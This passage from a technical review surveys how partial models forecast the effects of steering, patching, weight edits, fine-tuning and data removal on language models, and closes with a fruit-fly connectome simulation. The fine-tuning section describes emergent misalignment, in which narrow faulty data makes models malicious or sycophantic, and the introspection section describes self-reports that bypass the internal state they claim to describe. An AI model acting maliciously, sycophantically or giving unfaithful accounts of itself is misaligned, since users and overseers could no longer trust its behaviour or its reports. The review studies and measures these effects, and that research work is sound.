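A layer's steering gain is the change in the final concept score per unit of push added just before that layer. The surrogate computes it by multiplying the matrices of that layer and all later layers. Suppose three one-dimensional layers multiply a push by 3, 0.5 and 2, in that order. A push before the first layer has a gain of 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3, a push before the second has a gain of 0.5 × 2 = 1, and a push before the third has a gain of 2.

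The gains also determine how to divide a push among the layers. If energy is the sum of the squared pushes, the division that uses the least energy is the one where each push is proportional to its layer's gain. In the example, pushes of 3, 1 and 2 raise the score by 14 and use 9 + 1 + 4 = 14 units of energy. For the same increase, equal pushes of 2.33 use 16.3 units, and a single push of 7 before the last layer uses 49.

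### How well 32 dimensions predict the gain

Nettasinghe and Joseph tested the surrogates on ten classification datasets, including sentiment, toxicity and irony. They measured the real gains on prompts not used to build the surrogate. At each layer, they added 0.1 times the steering direction in one run and subtracted it in another, then divided the difference in scores by 0.2.

In GPT-2-large, the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains across layers was 0.99 or 1.00 on every dataset shown. The best layer for steering differed between tasks, so a fixed rule such as "always steer at the last layer" would often have led to a poor choice. The next table gives averages over the datasets, with 32 dimensions for every model.

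| Model | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

Nettasinghe and Joseph conclude that larger transformers are easier to approximate in this way. The evidence for a general trend is limited, because it comes from three models in one family and most of the improvement occurs between two of them. Some datasets were also already highly predictable in the smaller models. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) provides broader support for the linear approximation itself. Across several model families and sizes, a layer's Jacobians at different activations were strongly correlated.

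Agreement stayed high over a broad range of strengths when Nettasinghe and Joseph varied the push between 0.01 and 0.5. However, their measure is an easier test than forecasting the effect of actual steering, because it subtracts the results of two opposite pushes, which cancels any squared term. Suppose a push of u changes the score by u + 5u². Pushes of 0.1 and −0.1 change it by 0.15 and −0.05, so the measured gain is (0.15 − (−0.05)) / 0.2 = 1, exactly what a linear surrogate predicts. But the push of 0.1 on its own has an effect 50% larger than the surrogate forecasts. The correlations are also unaffected by any common error in the size of the predicted gains.

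The surrogate did help Nettasinghe and Joseph decide how to divide pushes among the layers of GPT-2-large. Its plan used the least energy, or tied for the least, on every dataset and target. Equal pushes often needed two to five times as much energy, and pushing only at the last layer often needed ten times as much. The surrogate supplied the proportions, but the researchers found the overall strength by trial on the real network. The result therefore supports the relative sizes of the predicted gains, but not their absolute sizes.

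### Forecasting the side effects of steering

Ong and colleagues tackled the harder problem of forecasting how steering a model towards one behaviour changes its other behaviours in whole written responses. Measuring these changes directly takes about 128,000 steered responses per model, because there are 67 behaviours to steer, 96 prompts, five strengths and four samples at each strength.

Their surrogate instead learns from 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered responses per model. For each behaviour j, a linear probe r_j estimates from the activations at a later layer how strongly a response shows that behaviour. A matrix W predicts the activations at that layer from those at the steering layer, four or five layers earlier. If v_i is the steering direction for behaviour i, the forecast effect on behaviour j is

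⟨W v_i, r_j⟩

The brackets mean that the two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry and the products added up.

For a two-dimensional example, let the steering directions be (1, 0) for thoroughness and (0, 1) for disclosing uncertainty. Let the probes at the later layer be (1, 0) and (0, 1) too, and let

W = [0.5, −1; 1, 0.5]

with the semicolon separating the rows. Steering towards thoroughness becomes W(1, 0) = (0.5, 1) at the later layer. The uncertainty probe reads 1, so the forecast is more disclosure. Steering towards disclosure becomes W(0, 1) = (−1, 0.5). The thoroughness probe reads −1, so the forecast is less thoroughness. The two steering directions are perpendicular, so a rule based on their similarity would have forecast no effect either way. The signs match the real asymmetry that Ong and colleagues measured between these behaviours in one model.

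They scored the forecasts by holding out one steered behaviour at a time and calculating the rank correlation between its predicted and measured side effects. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of steering directions | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Probes without W | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probes with W | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
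| Average measured effect on each behaviour | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.150 |
| Copying the most similar measured behaviour | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |

The last two rows require measurements from steering other behaviours. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect forecast to a score of between 0.83 and 0.91, so the surrogate captures a modest part of the pattern. The table covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. On all 67 behaviours, the surrogate's scores fell to between 0.22 and 0.30.

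The best version of the surrogate also depended partly on steering data. One setting controls how strongly the fit shrinks the entries of W, and Ong and colleagues chose it using the measured side effects of the behaviours that were not held out. With a fixed setting, the scores on the two Gemma models were 0.269 and 0.326, slightly below those of the probes without W.

The surrogate predicted the direction of an effect better than its size. On the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Predictions based on the similarity of steering directions got the sign right 66–75% of the time on their own largest predictions, and the difference from the surrogate could be due to chance. A list of the behaviours that steering usually affects was better than the surrogate at identifying those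 most at risk. Among the top five behaviours on that list, 42–54% had effects in the strongest tenth, compared with 25–34% for the surrogate's top five.

Most of the remaining error came from the probes. When Ong and colleagues ran the steering and gave the probes the actual change in activations, the scores were 0.327, 0.447 and 0.343, hardly better overall than with W. But when they refitted the probes to measured side effects, the scores on held-out steering directions rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The change in activations therefore contains much more information about the side effects than the original probes could extract. As with the omitted common cause discussed earlier, a probe trained on ordinary text can rely on things that accompany a behaviour without producing it.

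### Where linear forecasts stop holding

A linear forecast of token probabilities can fail even if steering changes every logit linearly, because probabilities must add up to 1. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed a simplified language model whose logits change linearly. They proved that as steering strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than tokens that express it. The probabilities of a few tokens most strongly associated with the concept keep rising and eventually make up almost all of the total. Experiments on eleven language models supported the theory.

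Suppose three tokens have logits of 2α, 2 + α and 4, where α is the steering strength. The second token's probability is 12% at α = 0, 33% at α = 2 and 12% again at α = 4. A linear forecast from the slope at α = 0 predicts 32% at α = 2, which is nearly right, and 52% at α = 4, which is more than four times the actual value. To predict what the model will write, it is therefore better to forecast the logits and then convert them to probabilities.

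The network's own layers make its response to steering nonlinear. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that for smooth layers and small steering strengths, the error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the strength. The error was negligible at the strengths used in its experiments. Ong and colleagues found some curvature within the range where steered text remained coherent. A test for nonlinearity was positive for 12–23% of prompts, compared with 5% expected by chance, but using a curve instead of a straight line improved the fit only a little. Similarly, the affine law for MLP neurons usually fails outside the neurons' natural range.

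A larger problem for linear surrogates arises if later layers undo a small push but not a large one. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) describes a direction that let probes detect hallucination with about 80% accuracy. Removing it from the residual stream did not prevent hallucination, and the signal reappeared in later layers within two or three steps. The paper proposes that the network undoes a push unless it moves the network's state across a boundary. Alternatively, the direction might accompany hallucination without causing it. If there is a boundary, a linear surrogate can represent a push that fades, but not the point at which pushes stop fading.

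Errors can also build up when a model's output feeds back into its input. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports sudden changes in long-run behaviour, and chaotic behaviour, in such a loop, with pushes of at most about 13% of the residual stream's average length. In a chaotic system, small forecast errors grow until the forecast is useless. An error of 0.001 that doubled on every pass would exceed 1 after ten passes. Ordinary text generation may behave differently because it feeds back discrete tokens rather than continuous values. The GPT-2 surrogates cover only a single pass, so they provide no evidence either way.

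A forecaster can avoid some of these difficulties by predicting only whether an intervention will work. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses a model's internal states, before the model has written its full response, to predict whether a steering attempt will succeed. Stopping a failed attempt early could save much of its computation, even without a forecast of how the text would change.

### Models that predict the results of patching

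A surrogate can also be a language model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer questions about patching experiments in words. They studied a fixed Qwen3-8B and trained either a copy of it or Llama-3.1-8B as the forecaster, using the results of past experiments.

A typical experiment used the prompts "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", each followed by a list of possible answers. The researchers took activations at one token of the second prompt, averaged them over a quarter of the layers, and patched the average into the same layers on the first prompt. The forecaster received the first prompt, the patch's location and the patched activation, which the researchers inserted as if it were a word embedding. It had to predict whether the answer would change and what the answer would be. About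 half the patches in the data changed the answer.

| Network patched | Forecaster | Both parts right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 48.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2% |

Each model predicted its own results better than the other model did. If Qwen were simply the stronger forecaster, it should have been better at predicting both models' results. The models scored low without training, so the fact that the experiment concerned their own activations was not enough to let them do the task.

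Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to "privileged access", meaning that a model can use its own internals in ways another model cannot. A related experiment gives this some support. They trained models to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B, and a copy of Llama-3.1-8B did better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Models with activations more like the target's also generally gave better descriptions.

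Training Qwen without the patched activation complicates this interpretation, because its accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, which was still higher than Llama's accuracy with the activation. Most of the forecast therefore came from the prompt and the location of the patch. Qwen may have an advantage because it already encodes how it tends to answer such prompts, which would help even if it didn't read the activation. Removing the layer or the token from the question made almost no difference, perhaps because the forecaster could infer them from what remained.

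*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) re-examined a different task, in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple probes given only the input embeddings matched or beat the models' own predictions, so a model can be accurate on that task without access to its internal state. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning for self-reports produces "causal bypass", in which the report does not depend on the internal state it is supposed to describe. Intervening on that state during training reduced the problem. A good check for any self-predicting model is therefore to change its internal state while keeping the prompt the same, and see whether its forecast changes correctly.

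### Learning from interventions on a known network

Researchers rarely know a language model's true structure, so they cannot easily tell whether a good forecaster has learned it. Tomaszewski could check because he designed the network himself. Its 24 components included redundant pairs, in which either member was enough, and synergistic pairs, which worked only together. He calls the method self-interventional learning, although the forecaster was a separate regression model.

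The forecaster learned from the interventions. Shuffling the pair results, so that each pair was matched with another pair's outcome, raised the mean error on unseen pairs from 0.014 to 0.074. Its forecasts also improved with more training pairs, but choosing pairs that looked informative in advance worked no better than choosing them at random.

In an earlier experiment on the same kind of network, however, the most accurate forecaster overall simply added up the measured effects of single ablations. Its mean error on unseen pairs was 0.004, compared with 0.027 for the learned forecaster. Addition contains no information about which components can replace each other, but it was nearly always right because most pairs did not interact. On a small set of pairs chosen because they did interact, its error rose to 0.054, while the learned forecaster's was 0.028.

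The learned forecaster captured part of the structure. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.54 for picking out the redundant pairs, while addition scored 0.01. For the synergistic pairs it scored 0.02, and it got the sign of their interaction right 18% of the time. Its lower error on the interacting pairs is not good evidence that it learned how they interact, because a version trained only on single ablations had an error of 0.021 on the same set.

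### Whether a successful forecast is an explanation

Under the definition Sharkey and colleagues use, a forecast shows understanding only if the forecaster reaches it through knowledge of the network's mechanisms. Causal abstraction is a less demanding standard for surrogates. If a surrogate predicts the right response to every push in a declared range, it is a valid higher-level model of those pushes. By this standard, the GPT-2 surrogate can explain that steering at a particular layer has little effect because later layers shrink the disturbance, although it can't explain which heads shrink it.

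Its 32 coordinates are not a unique description either. Replacing them with 32 mixtures of the same coordinates and adjusting the matrices to match would leave every forecast unchanged. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* makes a similar point about networks. If someone mixes a layer's activations in a reversible way and changes the next layer's weights to compensate, steering along the correspondingly mixed direction gives identical outputs. So even a complete record of how a network responds to steering would leave some facts about its internals undetermined.

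This matters little to someone who only wants to choose a steering strength, provided that the test covered similar prompts and strengths, but it matters more when the intervention changes. The GPT-2 surrogate has no variable for an individual head, so it can't forecast the effect of ablating one. A language model trained on patching results will answer almost any question about interventions, including kinds absent from its training data, and a reader can't tell from the fluency of an answer whether it is a forecast or a guess.

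## Forecasting the effects of weight edits and further training

Patching and steering affect a single run of a network, while weight edits and further training affect every later run. A partial model that predicts the effects of temporary changes well, such as a surrogate fitted to steering, can therefore fail on permanent ones.

### From one run to every run

A weight edit acts like steering with a strength and direction that depend on the prompt. Suppose a component multiplies its input by a weight of 2. On a prompt where the input is 3, halving the weight lowers the output from 6 to 3, the same as steering it by −3. On a prompt where the input is −4, halving the weight raises the output from −8 to −4, while steering by −3 would lower it to −11.

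Methods for editing facts rely on this dependence. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, explain that these methods treat the second matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory. It turns a "key" k, which encodes a subject such as Lionel Messi, into a "value" v, which encodes a fact about the subject. An edit changes W so that the same key gives a new value v*. The simplest such change is

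new W = W + (v* − v) kᵀ / (k · k)

For another key k′, this shifts the block's output by (k · k′) / (k · k) times the intended change. For example, if k is (1, 0), a prompt with the key (0, 1) gets none of the change, but a prompt with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of it. A researcher can therefore calculate the side effects at that layer without running the edited model. The effect on the model's answer also depends on the later layers.

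An edit can even fail on the fact it targets if the model reaches the answer through states the researcher did not consider. Park and Jo edited diffusion language models, which start with a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps. The standard method fits the edit to the fully masked answer. But to produce "Inter Miami", the model may fill in one word first and then predict the other from the half-finished answer. Edits worked well for one-token answers and less well as answers got longer. Also fitting the edit to half-finished answers restored much of the performance.

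A weight edit can also make a partial model out of date. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited single facts in the language model Gemma-2-2B, for instance changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. They then analysed the edited model with a cross-layer transcoder trained on the original. Over 20 trials, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, meaning that much more of the explanation ran through unexplained errors. The score hardly changed on prompts about neighbouring facts. Training the transcoder further on the edited model's activations for general text did not restore the score. A researcher planning a second edit to the same fact would therefore have a worse partial model than for the first.

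### When a swap flips a decision and a removal does not

Researchers often use patching to decide which component to remove. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows why this can go wrong, even in a network where every component acts independently. In his simplified network, the components' contributions add up to a score, and the sign of the score decides between two answers. Prompt A has a positive score and prompt B a negative one. Let c(A) and c(B) be one component's contributions on the two prompts, and s(B) the whole score on B. Then

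patching the component from A into B flips B's answer if c(A) − c(B) > −s(B)

removing the component flips B's answer if −c(B) > −s(B)

The effect of patching a component depends on the difference between its contributions on prompts A and B, while the effect of removing it depends only on its contribution on B. Neither quantity limits the other. Suppose two components each contribute 1 to the score on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, and nothing else affects the score. The score on A is then 2.

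| Change to the run on prompt B | Contributions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 and −0.5 | −1 |
| Patch either component from A | 1 and −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remove either component | 0 and −0.5 | −0.5 |

Patching either component flips the answer, but removing either one does not. Removing one component never changes the other's contribution, so there is no self-repair, although someone who saw only the removals might suspect it.

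This difference arises from swapping a contribution rather than removing it, although Khemais presents it as a difference between patching activations and ablating weights. He proves that deleting one component's contribution through its weights has exactly the same effect on a given prompt as deleting it from the activations. In his small trained transformers, the effects of the two deletions differed by less than 0.00001 logits. To forecast the effect of a weight ablation, a researcher should therefore ablate the matching activations at every token position, on the full range of prompts that the edited model will receive.

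He tested the theory on transformers trained to look up a value by its key. A marker in the prompt indicated whether the query showed the key itself or the key in code. In one network, patching a single MLP block flipped the answer in 85% of test pairs. With the same block's weights ablated, the network still answered 57% of the coded queries correctly, and nearly all its wrong answers came from treating the coded key as the key itself.

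In another network, a larger ablation caused the opposite error from a smaller one, so a researcher who extrapolated from the smaller one would have forecast the wrong kind of error. Ablating one attention head made the network decode 93% of the uncoded queries. Also ablating an MLP block in the same layer made it treat 97.7% of the coded queries as uncoded, while it answered 99.7% of the uncoded ones correctly.

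The additive theory's forecasts got worse as interaction effects grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations. In the first 14, a cut-off seemed to separate the ablations that the theory described well from the rest. Khemais then tested the cut-off on the other 25, where it failed, and withdrew the claim.

The companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026), looks for the same pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained language model, using five pairs of prompts for indirect object identification. For each pair, Khemais searched 364 heads and MLP blocks for up to six that would together restore one prompt's answer when patched into the other, then set all the selected components to zero.

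| Names in the prompts | Score recovered by patching | Difference between prompts left after ablation | Gap between patching and ablation effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Alice, Bob | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Sarah, Tom | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Anna, Mike | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Lucy, Sam | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

For Anna and Mike, patching six components fully restored the answer, but ablating them left 76% of the difference between the prompts. The results support the general warning against using one intervention to forecast the other, but they do not test the claim about single components, because Khemais patched and ablated whole circuits. The gap is an absolute value, so it does not show which effect was larger, and the theory gives no expected size to compare it with. Five prompt pairs from one task are too few to show how often the problem occurs.

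### Where a fact is and where to edit it

The best-known test of whether an internal analysis can guide a weight edit dates from 2023. Causal tracing is a form of denoising used to locate facts. The researcher adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. The more this raises the probability of "Seattle", the more information about the fact those layers are thought to carry. Two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, used average causal tracing results to choose which MLP layers to edit.

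Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this reasoning fact by fact. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and tried to make the model give a false answer instead. They measured success as

(probability of the new answer after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

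These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the poor results at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

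The positive relationship between tracing results and edit success was clearest when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noised prompt, as in causal tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit at one layer can override information from others. If so, tracing would correctly show where the original model carries the fact but would not predict where an edit will succeed.

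Later work adds another reason for the weak relationship. In examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. An edit has to work for all these wordings, so a layer found with only one of them may be a poor place to edit.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried editing at every layer of three language models on five datasets. Editing a single fixed layer for each model and dataset worked nearly as well as choosing the best layer separately for every fact. The table gives the success rates for GPT-2 XL.

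| Dataset | Best layer for each fact | Best fixed layer | Layer chosen by causal tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 100% | 98.7% | 94.2% |
| WikiBio | 89.0% | 82.6% | 68.9% |

The first two columns make the results look better than they should, because the researchers chose those layers using the same results. But layers chosen using 10% of the data also did well on the other 90%. The layers that worked well varied much more between models than between datasets, so researchers can use a few trial edits on one model to forecast the success of many later edits to it.

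Datta and colleagues also forecast the best layer to edit without making any edits. For each layer, they multiplied the gradient of the loss on the old fact by the gradient of the loss on the new one and summed the results over a sample of facts. Editing the layer with the highest total gave an overall editing score about 2% better on average than editing the layer chosen by causal tracing, and finding it was 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer. Causal tracing still did better than choosing a layer at random. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because tracing can identify a useful part of the network when averaged over many facts even if it is little help with individual ones.

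Other recent studies fit this reading. Park and Jo found that tracing and editing favoured the same broad region in diffusion models, the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. The best layers for editing did not exactly match the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by direct measurement. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares editing the traced layers of Gemma 3 with editing its last three layers. Using the traced layers raised the success rate only from 94.8% to 95.2%. It improved one measure of generalisation by about four points, but lowered one measure of how well the edit preserved other knowledge by more than two.

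### Forecasting a change of character from one direction

Further training usually changes far more than one fact. Some fine-tuning datasets with narrow faults, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Chen and colleagues proposed a very small partial model of such changes in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in activation space associated with a trait, such as malice or sycophancy. Their method uses it to score each training example before any fine-tuning:

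projection difference = v · (a(training response) − a(model's own response))

Here v is the persona vector, and a gives the activations for a response to the same prompt.

Suppose a training response has a projection of 3 on the "evil" direction. If the model's own response has a projection of 1, the difference is 2, and the example should push the model towards the trait. If the model's own response also has a projection of 3, the difference is 0, and the example should have little effect. A version that needs less compute, called the vector filter, leaves out the model's own response and would give the example a score of 3 in both cases.

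In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested these scores by changing the training data and retraining. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each with half harmless and half faulty examples. The faults were offensive or abnormal opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics. A language model then rated the fine-tuned models for malice and sycophancy from 0 to 100. If a method's scores are accurate, removing its highest-scoring examples should reduce the trait, and removing its lowest-scoring ones should increase it.

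The projection methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions. For malice, they outperformed standard influence functions (a slower, gradient-based method) on the opinion and medical datasets. They were much less reliable on the mathematics data, where the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples. A wrong calculation may not look malicious, even if training on many such calculations makes the model more malicious.

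Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the safest 5% of the data, as ranked by the vector filter, gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. This was the best of many combinations of method and dataset size, and the malice scores were all very low, so another test may not show an advantage of the same size.

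The forecast also requires the direction to keep its meaning during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona directions taken from early pretraining checkpoints could still steer the finished model. This makes it more plausible that a direction measured before fine-tuning will still be relevant afterwards, but it does not show how far fine-tuning on a particular dataset will move the model along that direction.

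Some similar methods need the trained model, so they can explain a change only after it happens. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) measures how a model's activations shift when training changes its behaviour. It then searches preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response, for training examples that push in the same direction. Altering the highest-ranked examples and retraining reduced the behaviour, so the analysis did forecast the effect of a further change to the data.

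Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied a model trained with rewards for solving mathematics problems. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to activations from before, during and after training, and identified the features that training had strengthened. Adding those features to the original model raised the share of correct answers in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Steering in random directions did not have this effect. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so the features mostly reproduced a change in how the model presented its answers.

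This is again an explanation after the fact, because Du and colleagues used the trained model to find the features and tried several steering strengths. Extrapolating from early training could also mislead. About 86% of the features' total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau, accuracy, scored regardless of format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. A forecast based on the early shift towards better formatting would probably have missed this improvement.

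### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would behave if one training example were missing and the model were trained again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example, q is a test query and L is the loss. The gradients ∇L describe how small changes in the weights would affect the loss on z and on q. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights. With n training examples, removing z should change the loss on q by about I(z, q) / n. A positive value means z helps the model with q.

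A model with one weight θ is small enough to check by hand. Its loss on an example y is (θ − y)² / 2, and training sets θ to the average of the examples. For the examples 1, 2, 3 and 10, θ is 4 and H is 1. The gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the forecast change in θ from removing it is −6 / 4 = −1.5. Retraining changes θ by −2, to the average of 1, 2 and 3. For a query with y = 5, the forecast rise in loss is 1.5, but the loss rises by 4, from 0.5 to 4.5. The forecast uses slopes measured at θ = 4, and removing one of four examples is too large a change for those slopes to be accurate.

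Removing one example from a large dataset is a much smaller change, but the formula has other problems. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that it assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss. Language models usually stop before that point, and their loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, so that H has no usable inverse. The usual corrections make the calculation possible but change what it estimates. Even an exact calculation may have limited value, because retraining with the examples in a different random order can also change the result. As with backup components, if two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may have no effect, while removing both erases the fact from the model.

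The Hessian of a language model is also too large to compute in full. The three methods that Sindlinger and colleagues compare simplify it in different ways, and all work with compressed gradients:

- GradSim ignores curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix.
- TrackStar estimates curvature from the gradients themselves, in separate blocks of weights, and so omits interactions between blocks.
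- K-FAC approximates the curvature of the model's linear layers as a product of smaller matrices.

Ignoring curvature can reverse the ranking of two training examples. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1) and the Hessian H has a curvature of 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. Training example P has the gradient (1, 1) and example Q has (3, 0). GradSim scores P at 2 and Q at 3. Dividing each weight's term by its curvature changes the scores to 1/10 + 1/0.1 = 10.1 for P and 3/10 = 0.3 for Q. P then ranks higher because it affects the second weight, which the rest of the training data barely constrains.

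The persona-vector forecast leaves out even more. To derive it, Kowal and colleagues start with an influence function for the strength of a trait instead of the loss on a query. They replace H with the identity, then do the same with the matrix that describes how a weight update on the training prompt changes activations on the test prompt. This leaves only the match between the persona vector and the training example's push on the activations. They approximate this push by the projection difference. The result no longer depends on the test prompt, which may be why the method does poorly when the training and test questions are very different.

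Their own method, concept influence, keeps both the Hessian and the test prompt. It separated harmful from harmless data better than standard influence functions on all four datasets. But it took about 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, excluding the time to invert the Hessian, compared with 142 seconds for the projection difference. Influence functions are also less practical for forecasting because they use gradients at the trained weights, so someone must fine-tune the model once before estimating what different data would have done. The projection difference needs only the model before fine-tuning.

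### Checking influence estimates by retraining

The usual test of an influence estimate is the linear datamodeling score, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data. For each subset, they forecast the model's output on a query by adding up the influence estimates of the examples in that subset. The score is the rank correlation between these forecasts and the retrained models' actual outputs, averaged over queries. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for example, uses 100 versions of GPT-2, each retrained on half of the text.

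Like other rank correlations, this score does not measure whether the forecasts are the right size. In the averaging example, removing any half of the examples changes θ by exactly twice the forecast amount, but this error would not lower the score. Sindlinger and colleagues also rescale all gradients to the same length so that a few very large ones do not dominate. The resulting scores can be used to rank examples but not to forecast how much the loss will change.

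Adding up the scores also assumes that each example has the same effect regardless of what else is in the data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundant examples make attribution less accurate, as expected if they can substitute for each other. Random halves are a limited test of this problem. If a fact appears in ten documents, nearly every random half will contain several of them, so the test rarely shows the effect of removing all ten.

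Sindlinger and colleagues designed a more targeted test. They removed every sentence with a given property from the training data, such as containing a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself"). They trained one GPT-2-style model with those sentences and another without them, on up to 5.6 billion tokens. If only the model trained on the full data preferred "himself" to "herself", the removed sentences had evidently taught it the rule, and an accurate influence method should rank them as highly influential on that preference. They ran similar tests with facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland.

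On average, the highest-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the property. The number of relevant examples, and how they were relevant, varied with the property, the size of the model and the influence method. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. These omissions are not necessarily errors, because a document can help a model learn a fact without stating it. But deleting the top-ranked documents may not be enough to make a model forget a fact, and checking whether it is requires retraining the model.

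## What models of brains and cells show

Biologists have little choice but to use partial models, because nobody can record every neuron in a large brain, measure the strength of every synapse (a connection between two neurons) or rerun an animal's brain from exactly the same state. Some of these models still predict the effects of interventions well. When others fail, the reasons are often clear enough to compare with the failures of partial models of AI.

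### A fly brain built from its wiring

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons of the adult fruit fly's brain. They took the wiring from a connectome, a map of neurons and synapses made with an electron microscope. They inferred whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets from the chemical transmitter it was predicted to release.

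Apart from their connections, all the simulated neurons are identical. Each rests at −52 millivolts and fires when its voltage reaches −45. When neuron j fires, the input to neuron i changes by

number of synapses from j to i × (+1 if j excites, −1 if j inhibits) × 0.275 millivolts

This input fades within a few milliseconds, and the voltage responds to it slowly. With these settings, a single spike must arrive through about 160 synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire, so weaker connections matter only when many spikes arrive close together.

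The 0.275 is the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues chose it so that strongly activating the sugar-sensing neurons would make MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (feeding tube), fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model omits the shapes of neurons, electrical connections, internal states and signalling by neuropeptides, which can act over long distances. It also assumes that no neuron fires without input.

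The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the fly brain's feeding region. For each type, the researchers bred flies in which red light activates those neurons, and watched whether the proboscis extended.

| | Extended | Did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to extend | 10 | 1 |
| Predicted not to extend | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types (95%), but predicting "no extension" every time would have been right about 92 (87%). More impressively, the model correctly predicted extension for 10 of the 14 types that cause it and wrongly predicted it for only one other type.

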